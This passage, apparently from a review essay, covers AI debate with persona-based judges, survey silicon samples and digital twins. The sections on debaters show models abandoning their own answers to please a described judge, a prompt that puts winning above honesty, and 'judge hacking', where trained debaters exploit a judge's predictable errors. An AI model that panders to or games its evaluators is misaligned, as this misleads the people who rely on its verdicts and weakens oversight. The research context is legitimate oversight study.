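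The consultancy result looks better for personas, with a large increase in agreement with people, from 52.2% to 64.7%. Accuracy alone cannot explain the increase, because people were right in 60% of these sessions, so even a judge that was always right would have agreed with them only 60% of the time. But the persona prompts could have raised agreement just by making the judge more trusting, without capturing anything about the individual. The published counts imply that people sided with the consultant in 327 of 448 sessions (73%), so a judge that always believed the consultant would have matched people more often than the personas did.

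These comparisons all used short factual claims, whereas *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared how models and people assessed more than 600 annotated debate speeches. Larger models came close to individual human judgments in some respects, but their overall judging behaviour differed substantially from people's. The models had not been given personas, so a persona would have to correct that difference as well as add a viewpoint.

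### Judges with assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues ran the second experiment on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computers and lab-grown embryo models. Each topic had one true and one false general belief, along with ten narrower questions that each had a true and a false answer. A "grounded" judge held the true general belief, and an "erroneous" judge held the false one.

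Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated each question in three rounds of up to 100 words per side. Both sides wrote at the same time, and the researchers presented every debate in both orders. They required each debater to reason from the general belief that fit its answer. For example, a debater arguing that America only explored supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s had to argue as if no reliable supersonic aircraft had ever existed.

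The human judges read only one debate each and had their own beliefs, while the researchers assigned beliefs to the model judges. Each judge chose between the two answers before the debate and again after it. The table gives the share of correct answers at both points.

| Judge | Grounded | Erroneous | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
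| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% |

People became more accurate overall, mostly because debate corrected many who began with a false belief. About 21% of the 92 participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. Consultancy did not improve people's accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after), although it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

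Claude Sonnet 4's overall figure combines two opposite changes. Judges with a true belief became slightly more accurate, while those with a false belief became slightly less accurate. In this run, either change could be due to chance. The pattern was stronger when the researchers asked a different question on the same topic after the debate. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 96.5% among judges with a true belief and fell from 14.7% to 5.6% among those with a false one. The same two changes appeared in seven more runs, in which judges read the debate individually before the researchers combined their votes or let them deliberate. With GPT-5.2, the gap between the two groups widened even more.

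An overall score near 50% here reflects judges following their assigned beliefs rather than guessing. Half the judges were assigned a false belief that favored the false answer, so a judge that always followed its belief would score exactly 50%, even if it could identify the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4 could answer most questions correctly without an assigned belief, scoring 85.3% before debate and 79.0% after it.

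Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest exception. Its judges with assigned false beliefs initially followed those beliefs more closely than any other model's, but about a fifth of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one after the debate. GPT-4o also improved in both groups. People with false beliefs ended at 44.4%, far above any of these models. Debate can change the answers of a judge with an assigned belief, but how much depends on the model, so a study of only one model could find either that debate moves these judges or that it doesn't.

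Consultancy affected Claude Sonnet 4 differently. Grounded judges fell from 92% to 75% and erroneous judges rose from 11% to 21%, as if both were deferring to whoever advised them. So the assigned belief could be dislodged. A single unopposed advisor moved erroneous judges towards the truth more often than a debate did, because the advisor sometimes argued for the truth and nobody defended the judge's belief.

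The three small open models used to test persona capping had a more basic problem, which was that the order of the arguments affected their judgments. Gemma responded mainly to order. With a true belief in its prompt, its score rose from 77% to 95% when the correct debater came first and fell to 29% when the same debater came second. Llama and Qwen showed weaker versions of this bias, and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no reliable sign of it. If a small model plays the nurse in one run and the student in another, and the order of the arguments differs, the two personas may disagree because of the order rather than their values.

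### A prior belief or an instruction

A prior belief is something that evidence can change. In probability theory, if *T* is the true answer, *F* the false one and *D* the debate, a judge should update according to

$$\frac{P(T\mid D)}{P(F\mid D)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(D\mid T)}{P(D\mid F)}.$$

The last fraction measures how strongly the debate favours the true answer. If it is 3, a judge who gave the true answer a 20% chance before the debate should give it 43% afterwards, and one who gave it 80% should give it 92%. The judges still disagree, but both have moved in the same direction. The two groups of people in the experiment also moved in the same direction on average, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 each moved in opposite directions depending on the belief they were assigned.

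People also sometimes move apart after reading the same evidence, especially if they trust different sources, so the judges' moving apart does not by itself prove that the models were behaving unlike people. But the prompt suggests a simpler explanation, which is that a model trained to follow instructions could reasonably interpret it as a request to stay in character. The prompt included the instruction to "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions". At the verdict, it included the judge's first answer and the instruction "You must take into account your previously stated belief". Under the prompt, the judge "may" change its mind, but only if the reasons were strong enough.

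A judge that treats its assigned belief as an instruction should follow it more exactly after reading a debate. Before the debate, the judge had to work out which answer fitted its belief, and it sometimes got this wrong. Each debater then argued from one of the two general beliefs, so the transcript made clear which answer belonged to which. GPT-5.2 matched this pattern. Its erroneous judges gave the answer that fitted their belief 83% of the time before the debate and 94% afterwards, and its grounded judges went from 86% to more than 99%.

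In the panel runs, Carro and colleagues found that judges' confidence also depended more on their assigned belief than on correctness. Confidence was about 10 points higher when an answer matched the belief, but only 3.5 points higher when it was correct. Judges assigned a false belief were therefore less confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. People's confidence was a better guide to accuracy. Among those who reported at least 75 out of 100 after the debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of everyone in the same pool.

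The ban on using general knowledge also kept model judges from checking debaters' claims against what they already knew, as people could. In one debate, the side defending the true answer mentions Concorde, the British-French airliner that began commercial supersonic flights in 1976. A person who had said that supersonic aircraft never existed might well remember Concorde and change their mind. A model judge's training data certainly included Concorde, but the judge is instructed to ignore that knowledge and treat the aircraft's existence as one debater's assertion.

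These results don't settle how the models reached their verdicts. Carro and colleagues warn that their instructions may conflict, and that some of the mixed results may reflect how models balance them. The differences between models fit this explanation, since erroneous judges using Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 moved in opposite directions despite receiving the same wording. People with false beliefs were also less confident, averaging 61 before the debate, while the erroneous models in the table averaged between 77 and 96. Some of these people had probably just guessed, which would make their beliefs easier to correct.

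For moral questions, the distinction matters more than accuracy does. Suppose the student and the nurse both start out against the assisted-dying law, but the nurse opposes it only because she fears coercion. If both prompts say "You oppose assisted dying" and the judge treats this as an instruction, it will vote against the law for both personas, even after a debate that resolves the nurse's worry. Its vote will look faithful to the student's view but will misrepresent the nurse's. A researcher could test for this by including each persona's reasons in the prompt, then running one debate that answers those reasons and another that answers an unrelated objection.

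### What separates the two experiments

GPT-4o judged debates in both experiments, so the choice of model cannot explain why the results differed. In the COVID-19 debates, it was right 69.8% of the time without a persona or assigned belief and 78.5% of the time with one, a gain of about 9 points. Its accuracy on the technology debates was about 24 points lower with a persona or assigned belief, at 60.9% compared with 84.8%.

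Rahman and colleagues gave the judge a real person's answers to thirteen questions, and most of those answers did not determine whether a particular claim was true. For example, a person can distrust vaccines and still know that men often have more antibodies than women after an infection. Carro and colleagues gave the judge a single belief designed to imply one of the two answers, and it was false in half the cases. A judge could follow the first kind of persona closely and still be right most of the time, but a judge that closely followed the second kind would be right only about half the time.

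The instructions also differed. In the COVID-19 experiment, the final request asked the judge to compare the debaters' evidence and decide who had the stronger case. It never mentioned the persona's beliefs, so GPT-4o could adopt the persona and still mostly ignore it when judging. In the technology experiment, the final request made the belief central to the decision. Carro and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the difference in results depends on how strongly an induced belief overrides what the model already knows, and in their experiment the override was strong.

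It is impossible to say how much each of these differences contributed, because the experiments also used different topics, debaters and evidence, and only the COVID-19 judges could ask the debaters questions. It would help a great deal to run the same debates with the same model and personas, varying only the instruction about changing one's mind. If accuracy ranged from 60% to 78% across versions of the instruction, the wording alone could account for the gap between the two experiments.

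Both results are evidence that persona judges do not faithfully represent people with the assigned views. The COVID-19 personas matched people no better than the default judge did, and the judges given erroneous beliefs about technology shifted less in response to arguments than people with the same beliefs. A developer who only wants accurate verdicts may prefer judges like the COVID-19 personas, but neither result justifies presenting a verdict as what a vaccine sceptic, or anyone else, would have concluded.

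### Whose argument it is

The debaters in both experiments had names or labels but no social identity. In real arguments, people often know who is speaking and tend to favour members of their own group. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with personas also favour their own group, even when that means accepting a wrong answer.

They started with a persona from a large collection of invented Americans and had a model write six variants of it, from "completely unrelated" to "almost same". The three most similar variants counted as the persona's in-group and the other three as its out-group. A model with the original persona first answered a multiple-choice question alone. It then saw the answers of two peers, one from each group, and answered again. The researchers looked only at cases where the first answer had been right, and subtracted one probability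 from another:

$$TC = P(\text{adopts in-group peer's wrong answer}) - P(\text{adopts out-group peer's wrong answer}).$$

They call this the tribe coefficient. It is zero if the peer's identity makes no difference.

When both peers were wrong, all three models tested (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B) adopted the similar peer's answer more often, and the difference grew as the two peers became less alike. The same wrong content was more persuasive when attributed to the similar peer, so the bias was not due to similar peers arguing better. Removing the persona descriptions while keeping the answers eliminated most of the bias.

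In a further test, one peer had the right answer. Accuracy rose much more when that peer belonged to the in-group, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from the out-group. One wrong in-group peer influenced GPT-4o more than three wrong out-group peers did. The bias was also stronger in subjects where the model was less accurate to begin with. Across 57 academic subjects, the correlation between GPT-4o's accuracy and its tribe coefficient was −0.70.

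That last pattern is a bad sign for debate, which people want to use on questions the judge cannot answer alone. It may also affect value questions. In one variant, GPT-4o judged how well a premise supported a conclusion in cases with no definitive answer, and similar peers still influenced it more than less similar ones did.

These peers gave advice in a short exchange, so the size of the effect in a full debate is unknown. The effect would matter most if a transcript identified the debaters, for instance by telling the nurse persona that one of them is also a nurse. The simplest countermeasure is to leave such details out. Telling the model to judge arguments only on their logic also reduced the bias, by more than either of the two more elaborate prompts Lei and colleagues tried.

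Whether a designer should remove a judge's bias toward similar speakers depends on the judge's purpose. The bias is a fault if the judge is supposed to find the truth, but some of it may be faithful if the judge is supposed to decide as a particular person would, because real people show it too. Lei and colleagues did not compare their models with people, so their results do not show whether the personas are more or less tribal than the people they describe.

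## How debaters adapt to a judge's known viewpoint

A debater that knows the judge's viewpoint can choose arguments to suit the judge. Persona judges make this easy because each one has a written description that a researcher can show the debaters.

### The incentive to argue from the judge's premises

An argument works only on a judge who accepts its premises. Establishing a new premise takes up space in a short debate, so debaters can usually save space by starting from something the judge already believes.

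Suppose the debater defending the assisted-dying law will face either the retired nurse or the devout student, with equal probability, and has two arguments available. One is that people should control their own deaths, which would persuade the nurse 80% of the time and the student 10%. The other is that a state which enforces one religious view of death could later restrict other religious practices, including the student's. That would persuade the nurse 60% of the time and the student 40%. If *a* is an argument and *v* is the judge's viewpoint, a debater that does not know the viewpoint should choose the argument that maximises

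$$\sum_v P(v)\,P(\text{win}\mid a, v).$$

A debater that doesn't know the judge's viewpoint does best with the argument about religious freedom, which wins 50% of the time on average, compared with 45% for the argument about control. A debater that knows the viewpoint can talk about control to the nurse and religious freedom to the student, and win 60% of the time. These numbers are invented, but against a given opponent, knowing the judge can never lower the best win rate a debater could achieve. Training that rewards winning therefore pushes debaters to use whatever they know about the judge.

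### Translation, pandering and stereotypes

Some of this adaptation is desirable. The argument about religious freedom gives the student a reason he can assess by his own values, while an argument only about personal control would give him little to consider. This is translation, in which the debater keeps its position and its facts but connects them to the judge's values.

A debater panders when it seeks the judge's approval without giving a reason for its position. It might praise a religious judge's faith, leave out facts the judge would dislike or, if it can choose a side, argue for whatever the judge already thinks. Comparing what a debater tells different judges can reveal pandering. The debater may give each judge different reasons, but the facts it states should stay the same. If it tells one judge that doctors will examine every case and tells another, who distrusts doctors, that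 they will hardly be involved, it is misleading at least one of them.

A debater can also exploit a stereotype. For example, it might build its case on a cleric's ruling because it assumes the devout student will obey any cleric, even though his persona does not include that trait. A real student might find this insulting, but a model playing him might not, because it learned from text similar to the debater's and may associate the same things with Muslims. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o played both the debaters and the persona judges. In such a setup, an argument could win because the debater and the judge share a mistake about the people represented.

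### Choosing a side to suit the judge

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether debaters would abandon their own answer to please a judge. They collected 300 questions without agreed answers. Most were about moral scenarios, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Others were opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

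The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers asked each model every question five times and treated its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145. This probably removed many of the hardest questions. Some of the remaining ones are barely dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should lie to a client about certifications.

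For these questions, the researchers wrote judge personas likely to disagree with the model's belief. A model that put duty ahead of retribution, for example, faced a vindictive judge inclined towards vigilante justice. In the prompt, the researchers described the judge, told the model its goal was to convince that judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend.

When the prompt described the judge's persona, the models tended to choose the persona's side over their own. Without that description, they rarely abandoned their own answer. The difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where no opponent would contradict them, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

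Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, but the instructions encouraged it. A debater that has to win and may choose either side has good reason to choose the one the judge prefers. Most debate experiments assign the sides, so debaters can adapt only their arguments. This experiment provides less evidence about that kind of adaptation, because the researchers ran no full debates without the persona in the debaters' prompts.

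Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, judged the debates. It was instructed to be analytical and objective, and it never received the persona described to the debaters. A debater could therefore prepare for a vindictive judge and face one that was supposed to be impartial. The experiment measures how debaters adapt to a description of a judge, but it cannot show whether the adaptation would have worked, because no judge gave verdicts in persona.

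### Winning with and against their own beliefs

The researchers then compared how persuasive the models were when they defended their own answers and when they opposed them. In the main version, both debaters wrote at the same time, for three rounds of about 200 words each, and every pair argued both sides of every question. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess, on which the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player wins:

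$$P(\text{1 beats 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time. Overall, o3 scored 110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.9, GPT-4o scored −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −88.3. o3 won 61% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, 69% against GPT-4o and 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

To isolate the effect of belief, the researchers treated each model as two players, one defending the model's own answers and one opposing them. All four models were rated higher when they defended their own answers, in both debate and consultancy. In a second version of the debates, where the debaters took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 nearly equalled o3 when both defended their beliefs. It fell well behind overall because it did much worse when arguing against its beliefs.

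Carro and colleagues interpret this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The judge's own opinions could also explain it. Across the 24 verdicts on each question, the judge picked the same side 84.5% of the time on average, even though the debaters swapped sides. If only debating skill had mattered, swapping would have produced an even split. The researchers also infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

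The four debaters also seem to have agreed with one another on most questions, since the researchers could sort the scenarios by the moral norm the models put first. If the judge agreed with them too, a debater defending its own belief was usually defending the judge's belief as well, and its advantage may have come from that agreement rather than from sincerity. Rerunning the debates with a judge that really had the persona would help separate the two explanations, because the debater's belief and the judge's would then conflict.

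The ratings of argument quality also fit this second explanation. GPT-5-chat, another OpenAI model, compared pairs of arguments that the same debater had written on the same question, one for its own belief and one against it, and was not told which was which. It preferred the arguments against the debater's belief for relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). When asked which argument was less attacking, it chose the one against the debater's belief 46.4% of the time, so debaters were slightly more combative when they argued against their own belief.

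Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments. Defending an unpopular answer may also take more explanation, whether or not the debater believes it. Whatever the reason, the better-rated arguments tended to be on the losing side, as one would expect if the judge voted partly for the answer it already preferred. Knowing that preference in advance would then help a debater a lot.

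The second speaker also had an advantage when it could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying. It won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each pairing had 290 debates, and an unbiased judge would give the second speaker more than 162 wins only about 2% of the time. A second speaker that knows the persona could save its appeal to the judge's values for the final turn, when its opponent can no longer respond, but simultaneous turns remove that opportunity.

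### Known and hidden personas

Rahman and colleagues did use judges with the persona. The judges' accuracy was 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If each condition had about as many debates as the human experiment (448), its margin of error would be more than five percentage points.

The debaters that knew the persona received the judge's full profile. The equivalent prompt for consultants told them to keep the persona in mind and "use it to your advantage". It also said that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

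The debaters may still have adapted to the persona even though accuracy was similar. Both sides knew the persona, so their efforts to exploit it may have cancelled out. The claims were also factual and the debaters had sources to cite, which gave them less opportunity to appeal to values than a debate on assisted dying would.

Comparing the arguments themselves would be more informative. Rahman and colleagues counted persuasion strategies in the human experiment, where debaters had no profile of the judge. The debaters pointed to conflicting evidence on 67% of claims, for both mainstream and sceptical judges, and rarely told stories or tried to build rapport. Repeating the count for debates where debaters knew the judge's persona would show whether they changed their approach.

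### Judge hacking

In all these experiments, the debaters worked only from their prompts. A debater in training can also learn from thousands of verdicts which arguments a judge falls for. Carro and colleagues (2026) use the term "judge hacking", which they take from Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), for cases where AI systems learn to exploit a judge's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) had already considered debaters that might find a "bug" in a human judge, or use bribes and threats that work as long as the judge believes them.

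Judge hacking depends on errors that a debater can predict. Voudouris (2026) argued in a talk at Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, that when a judge's errors are systematic, debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. As a partial remedy, he proposed a jury whose members make different errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from his employer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

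Two other studies tested related problems. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined whether adding rhetorical strategies to one side's arguments gives that side an advantage with human judges, even when the question has a known answer. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small models against model judges, without debate, in 12 combinations. In 11, the trained model's accuracy rose and then fell. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less severely. The correlation was −0.69, but with only 12 combinations, its plausible range is −0.94 to −0.14.

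Personas may make judge hacking easier, but this is an inference because neither study used them. A debater can learn from the persona in advance what the judge is inclined to believe. The persona may also make the judge's responses more uniform than real people's. Real students with the same beliefs would react differently to the same flattering argument, but if a model gives nearly the same answer every time it plays the student, one trick can fool it every time. Telling the judge to ignore general knowledge, as the 2026 experiment did, would remove another defence.

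A persona could also make a judge harder to manipulate, since a debater gains nothing from flattering a judge that always follows its assigned belief. The 2026 experiment does not show whether this is true, because the researchers hid the judges' beliefs from the debaters and assigned each debater a fixed answer. They also describe their results as evidence about average rather than worst-case performance.

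Judge hacking is also hard to recognise on value questions. Kenton and colleagues call a judge hacked when a system fools it into incorrectly giving a high reward, but there is no answer key for which verdict on assisted dying is incorrect. For a persona judge, the standard can instead be fidelity, and judge hacking is then a loss of fidelity caused by the debater. A researcher who checked the student persona against real students before training the debaters would need to check it again afterwards, using the arguments the debaters learned to make.

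### Hiding the persona

The simplest remedy is to hide the persona from debaters. The 2025 experiment supports this, because models rarely abandoned their own answers without a description of the judge. In the COVID-19 debates, hiding the persona had little or no effect on accuracy.

On value questions, hiding the persona could do more harm, because it also prevents translation. If the nurse's only worry is coercion and the debaters do not know it, they may spend every round on personal freedom, which she already accepts. She would then vote against the law over a worry the debaters could have answered. Debaters would neglect minority views most, because the formula above weights each viewpoint by how common it is among the judges. A view held by 3% of them would barely affect which argument a debater chose.

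It is also hard to keep the judge's persona secret during training. If the same persona judges every debate, the debaters gradually learn its preferences from the rewards, so the personas have to vary. The judge's questions can also reveal its persona. One compromise is for the judge to state its main objection after the opening arguments. The debaters could then address a nurse persona's worry about coercion without being told her age, religion or politics, although they might guess some of these.

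Researchers could test whether disclosure does more good than harm by running the same debates with the judge's persona hidden, truthfully disclosed, or falsely disclosed. They could then show the winning arguments to real people who fit the true description. Arguments that successfully put a position in terms of the judge's values should persuade those people too, while arguments that exploit a stereotype should work mainly on the model.

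## How closely personas match the opinions of real groups

Most evidence on how closely personas match real groups comes from comparing silicon samples with the real surveys they imitate. This is far cheaper than asking people to judge debates, and the surveys already exist. The results range from encouraging to very poor, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a match.

### Four tests and what they miss

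The simplest test is to compare the personas' average answer with the real group's. If 62% of nurses support the assisted-dying law and 58% of nurse personas do, the error is four percentage points. But groups with very different opinions can have the same average. On a five-point scale, a group split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same average as a group in which everyone answers 3.

The Wasserstein distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence show that difference because they compare whole distributions of answers, but neither accounts for who gave which answer.

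To test how closely personas match individuals, researchers pair each persona with the person it copies. They can measure the gap between the two answers, or calculate the correlation across all the pairs, which is high if people who score above average have personas that also score above average. Correlation doesn't measure differences in overall level, so personas that all answered two points too high could still correlate perfectly with the people they copy.

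Researchers can also test whether the personas reproduce relations between variables, such as whether people who trust doctors are more likely to support the law. An example with four invented nurses shows how these tests can give different results.

| Nurse | Trusts doctors | Real verdict on the law | Persona's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | For | Against |
| Beth | Yes | For | Against |
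| Carol | No | Against | For |
| Dina | No | Against | For |

Half the nurses and half their personas support the law, so the average and the distribution match exactly, even though every persona gives the wrong verdict for its nurse. The nurses who trust doctors support the law but their personas oppose it, so the relation between trust and support is also reversed.

Now suppose the personas also answer the question about trust, and get it wrong for all four nurses. The personas that trust doctors then support the law, just as the real nurses who trust doctors do. The averages, the distributions and the relation between the questions are all correct, even though every individual answer is wrong. These errors would not matter for a panel that only has to represent nurses as a group, because the personas hold the same combinations of views as the nurses, but a digital twin of Ana would fail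 completely.

### The first results and the replies

Argyle and colleagues reported that correlations among their silicon samples' answers to a set of political questions resembled those among real respondents' answers. They also compared simulated and real votes person by person, using a correlation measure for yes-or-no answers. Both tests used American electoral politics, where a few known traits predict a great deal about how people answer and vote.

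*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) covered a much wider range of subjects, using 1,498 questions from American surveys by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. It used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far models' answers were from people's. Models trained on human feedback came closest to the opinions of wealthier, educated and liberal Americans, so a persona prompt has to shift their default answers further to represent a conservative retiree than a liberal graduate. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch.

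Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, used the same election surveys as Argyle and colleagues. They gave ChatGPT the traits of real respondents from 2016 and 2020 and asked it for ratings of warmth towards various social and political groups. In regressions, the relations between traits and ratings differed from those among real people. Minor changes in the wording of the prompt changed the distribution of answers, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period. A persona that matched its group when validated may therefore not match it later, because the company that runs the model can change it.

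### Synthetic polls against real polls

The models in those studies are now several generations old, but newer ones have not been shown to match the opinions of real groups reliably. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (September 2026), Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center compared surveys of digital twins with high-quality polls of the public. They concluded that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they add that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between groups.

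Personas are least accurate for some of the groups that a designer would most want them to represent. For example, a designer would include a conservative retiree on a panel because a default judge may not reflect that viewpoint.

Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in synthetic surveys failing, has run several tests with a similar outcome. According to its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the company's first test came within four percentage points of real polls overall on frequently asked political questions, but the average error for subgroups was 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest ones.

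Errors for different groups can cancel. If personas understate support for a policy by 10 points among Republicans and overstate it by 10 points among an equal number of Democrats, the total is exactly right. Some of the error in small subgroups also comes from the human survey data, since a random sample of 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points. A 30-point error in a small subgroup is therefore weaker evidence against personas than it appears, but sampling noise would not explain why Pew found larger errors for Republicans, who are not a small group.

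Adding more personas does little to reduce the error. When Morris, Leff and Enns increased a simulated population from 500 members to 5,000 in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7. A tenfold increase in a random sample of real people would cut sampling error by about two thirds, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The personas' error hardly changed because it was mostly a shared bias. A panel of a hundred persona judges would have the same problem if they all ran on one model.

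Election results allow personas to be checked without relying on another survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts of the margin between the two main parties in 14 races. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for averages of real polls. With only 14 races, the gap could be due to chance, and the synthetic data did not do terribly. But it showed no advantage over asking people, even on voting, the subject that made silicon samples well known.

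### Predicting individuals

Matching an individual's opinions is harder than matching a group's, and judging how well a persona does it requires a fair standard of comparison. Chen and colleagues compared personas with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same combination of demographic traits, and with simple statistical models trained on the same data. If a persona is no more accurate than these, the language model adds nothing to what can be predicted from demographics alone.

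None of the four models tested, which ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, beat the strongest of these baselines. On ten questions about American social attitudes, the models at best tied with the lookup table. On sixteen questions about values in 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. Giving partial credit for near misses did not close the gap. The same models reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well, so matching a population's answers is poor evidence that a model can predict an individual member's answers.

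Those personas contained only demographic and political traits. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, tested how much a detailed record of one person would add. Their participants, drawn from a panel representative of the United States, had already spent an average of 145 minutes answering 500 questions on subjects such as personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money. The researchers put each person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to create that person's digital twin. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 preregistered outcomes, on both the participants and their twins. The studies covered subjects such as politics, privacy, news and job choices.

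They measured accuracy as

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{twin's answer} - \text{person's answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}},$$

averaged over people. If Ana answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 4, the twin scores 0.67. The twins' average was 0.748, which sounds impressive until one sees that random answers scored 0.629. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, a respondent that always chose the middle would score 0.75.

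The result looks even better when divided by people's own consistency. In an earlier study of the same sample, people answered the same questions twice, and their two sets of answers agreed at 0.817. The twins reached 92% of that level, but random answers would have reached 77%, so a claim that a twin is "90% as accurate as the person" needs a baseline.

Twins given the full record of 500 answers were not significantly more accurate than personas given only 14 demographic facts (p = 0.37). The full record did improve the correlation across individuals, which was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. It averaged 0.197, which means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people.

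On a measure of how much people felt they lacked control, giving the twins the full record instead of demographics alone raised correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins became much better at ranking people but came barely any closer to the exact answers people gave. If a judge returns only a verdict for or against, a better ranking helps when it changes the verdict and may otherwise make no difference.

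The twins have some value despite the low correlation. Peng and colleagues estimate that a conventional machine-learning model would need answers from about 180 people in the new study to do as well, whereas the twins needed none. On group averages, however, the twins did no better than the demographic personas. Their averages differed from the real ones by about a third of a standard deviation, and the researchers roughly calculate that asking about ten real people would give an equally good estimate. Before building a large panel of digital twins to predict how nurses would vote, it is therefore worth comparing its cost with that of surveying ten nurses.

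### Combinations of views that nobody holds

A persona judge needs to combine several beliefs to decide a debate. On assisted dying, these may include its religion, its trust in doctors and its view of the state. Even if each belief is as common among the personas as among real people, the personas could combine them in ways that real people don't.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a test for this. They treated each respondent's answers to 100 questions as one point, so that two people who answer alike are close together. For every real person, they found the distance to the nearest simulated one. They then compared those distances with the distances between real people:

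$$\text{respondent coverage gap} = \frac{d^{95}_{H \to G}}{d^{95}_{H \to H}}.$$

The numerator is the distance within which 95% of the real people (*H*) have a simulated neighbour (*G*). The denominator is the distance within which 95% of them have another real person as a neighbour. A second sample of real people should score about 1, and a higher score means some people have nobody like them in the simulation. Because it uses the 95th percentile, the measure mostly reflects the people the simulation covers worst, which suits a panel meant to include unusual views.

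The researchers tested six models on two surveys of Americans, one about values and one about politics. They grouped respondents by demographic traits and generated 100 personas for each group. They also built three simulations without a language model. The first drew each answer separately from the group's real answers. This ignores how answers to different questions are related, so it can produce a person who prays every day but considers religion unimportant. The second, a latent class model, treated the group as a mixture of two types of people, each with its own typical answers. The third, a copula, reproduced how the answers to each pair of questions were related.

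| Simulated respondents | Gap on the values survey | Gap on the politics survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Latent class model | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Each answer drawn separately | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

All six models did worse than the simulation that ignored every link between questions. Some models produced simulated people who were too typical, and others, especially on politics, produced people unlike any in the sample. The statistical simulations had an advantage because they used the real answers of the people they were trying to match. Kumagae and Kaneko gave the models the same help by adjusting the models' answers until each question had the right distribution, but the models still did worse than the copula.

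Older tests can miss this kind of failure. The researchers took a measure of how questions relate to each other from Williams and colleagues (2026) and applied it to the simulation that drew each answer separately. The simulation scored 0.994 on the values survey, almost the same as the 0.995 that two halves of the real sample scored against each other. The measure compares patterns across demographic groups, so shuffling answers among the people within a group does not change the score.

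Generating more personas narrowed the gap slowly. With 10,000 personas for every 100 people, three of the models still had gaps between 1.09 and 1.13 on part of the values survey, while drawing answers separately had given a gap of 1.00. Using stronger models, such as GPT-5.4, usually helped a little. Showing the model all the answers a persona had already given, instead of at most three as in the main experiment, reduced the gap for every model on both surveys. None of these changes beat the copula, but showing a persona judge its earlier answers takes little extra work and may keep a student persona from expressing views that no such student holds.

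### What a country label contributes

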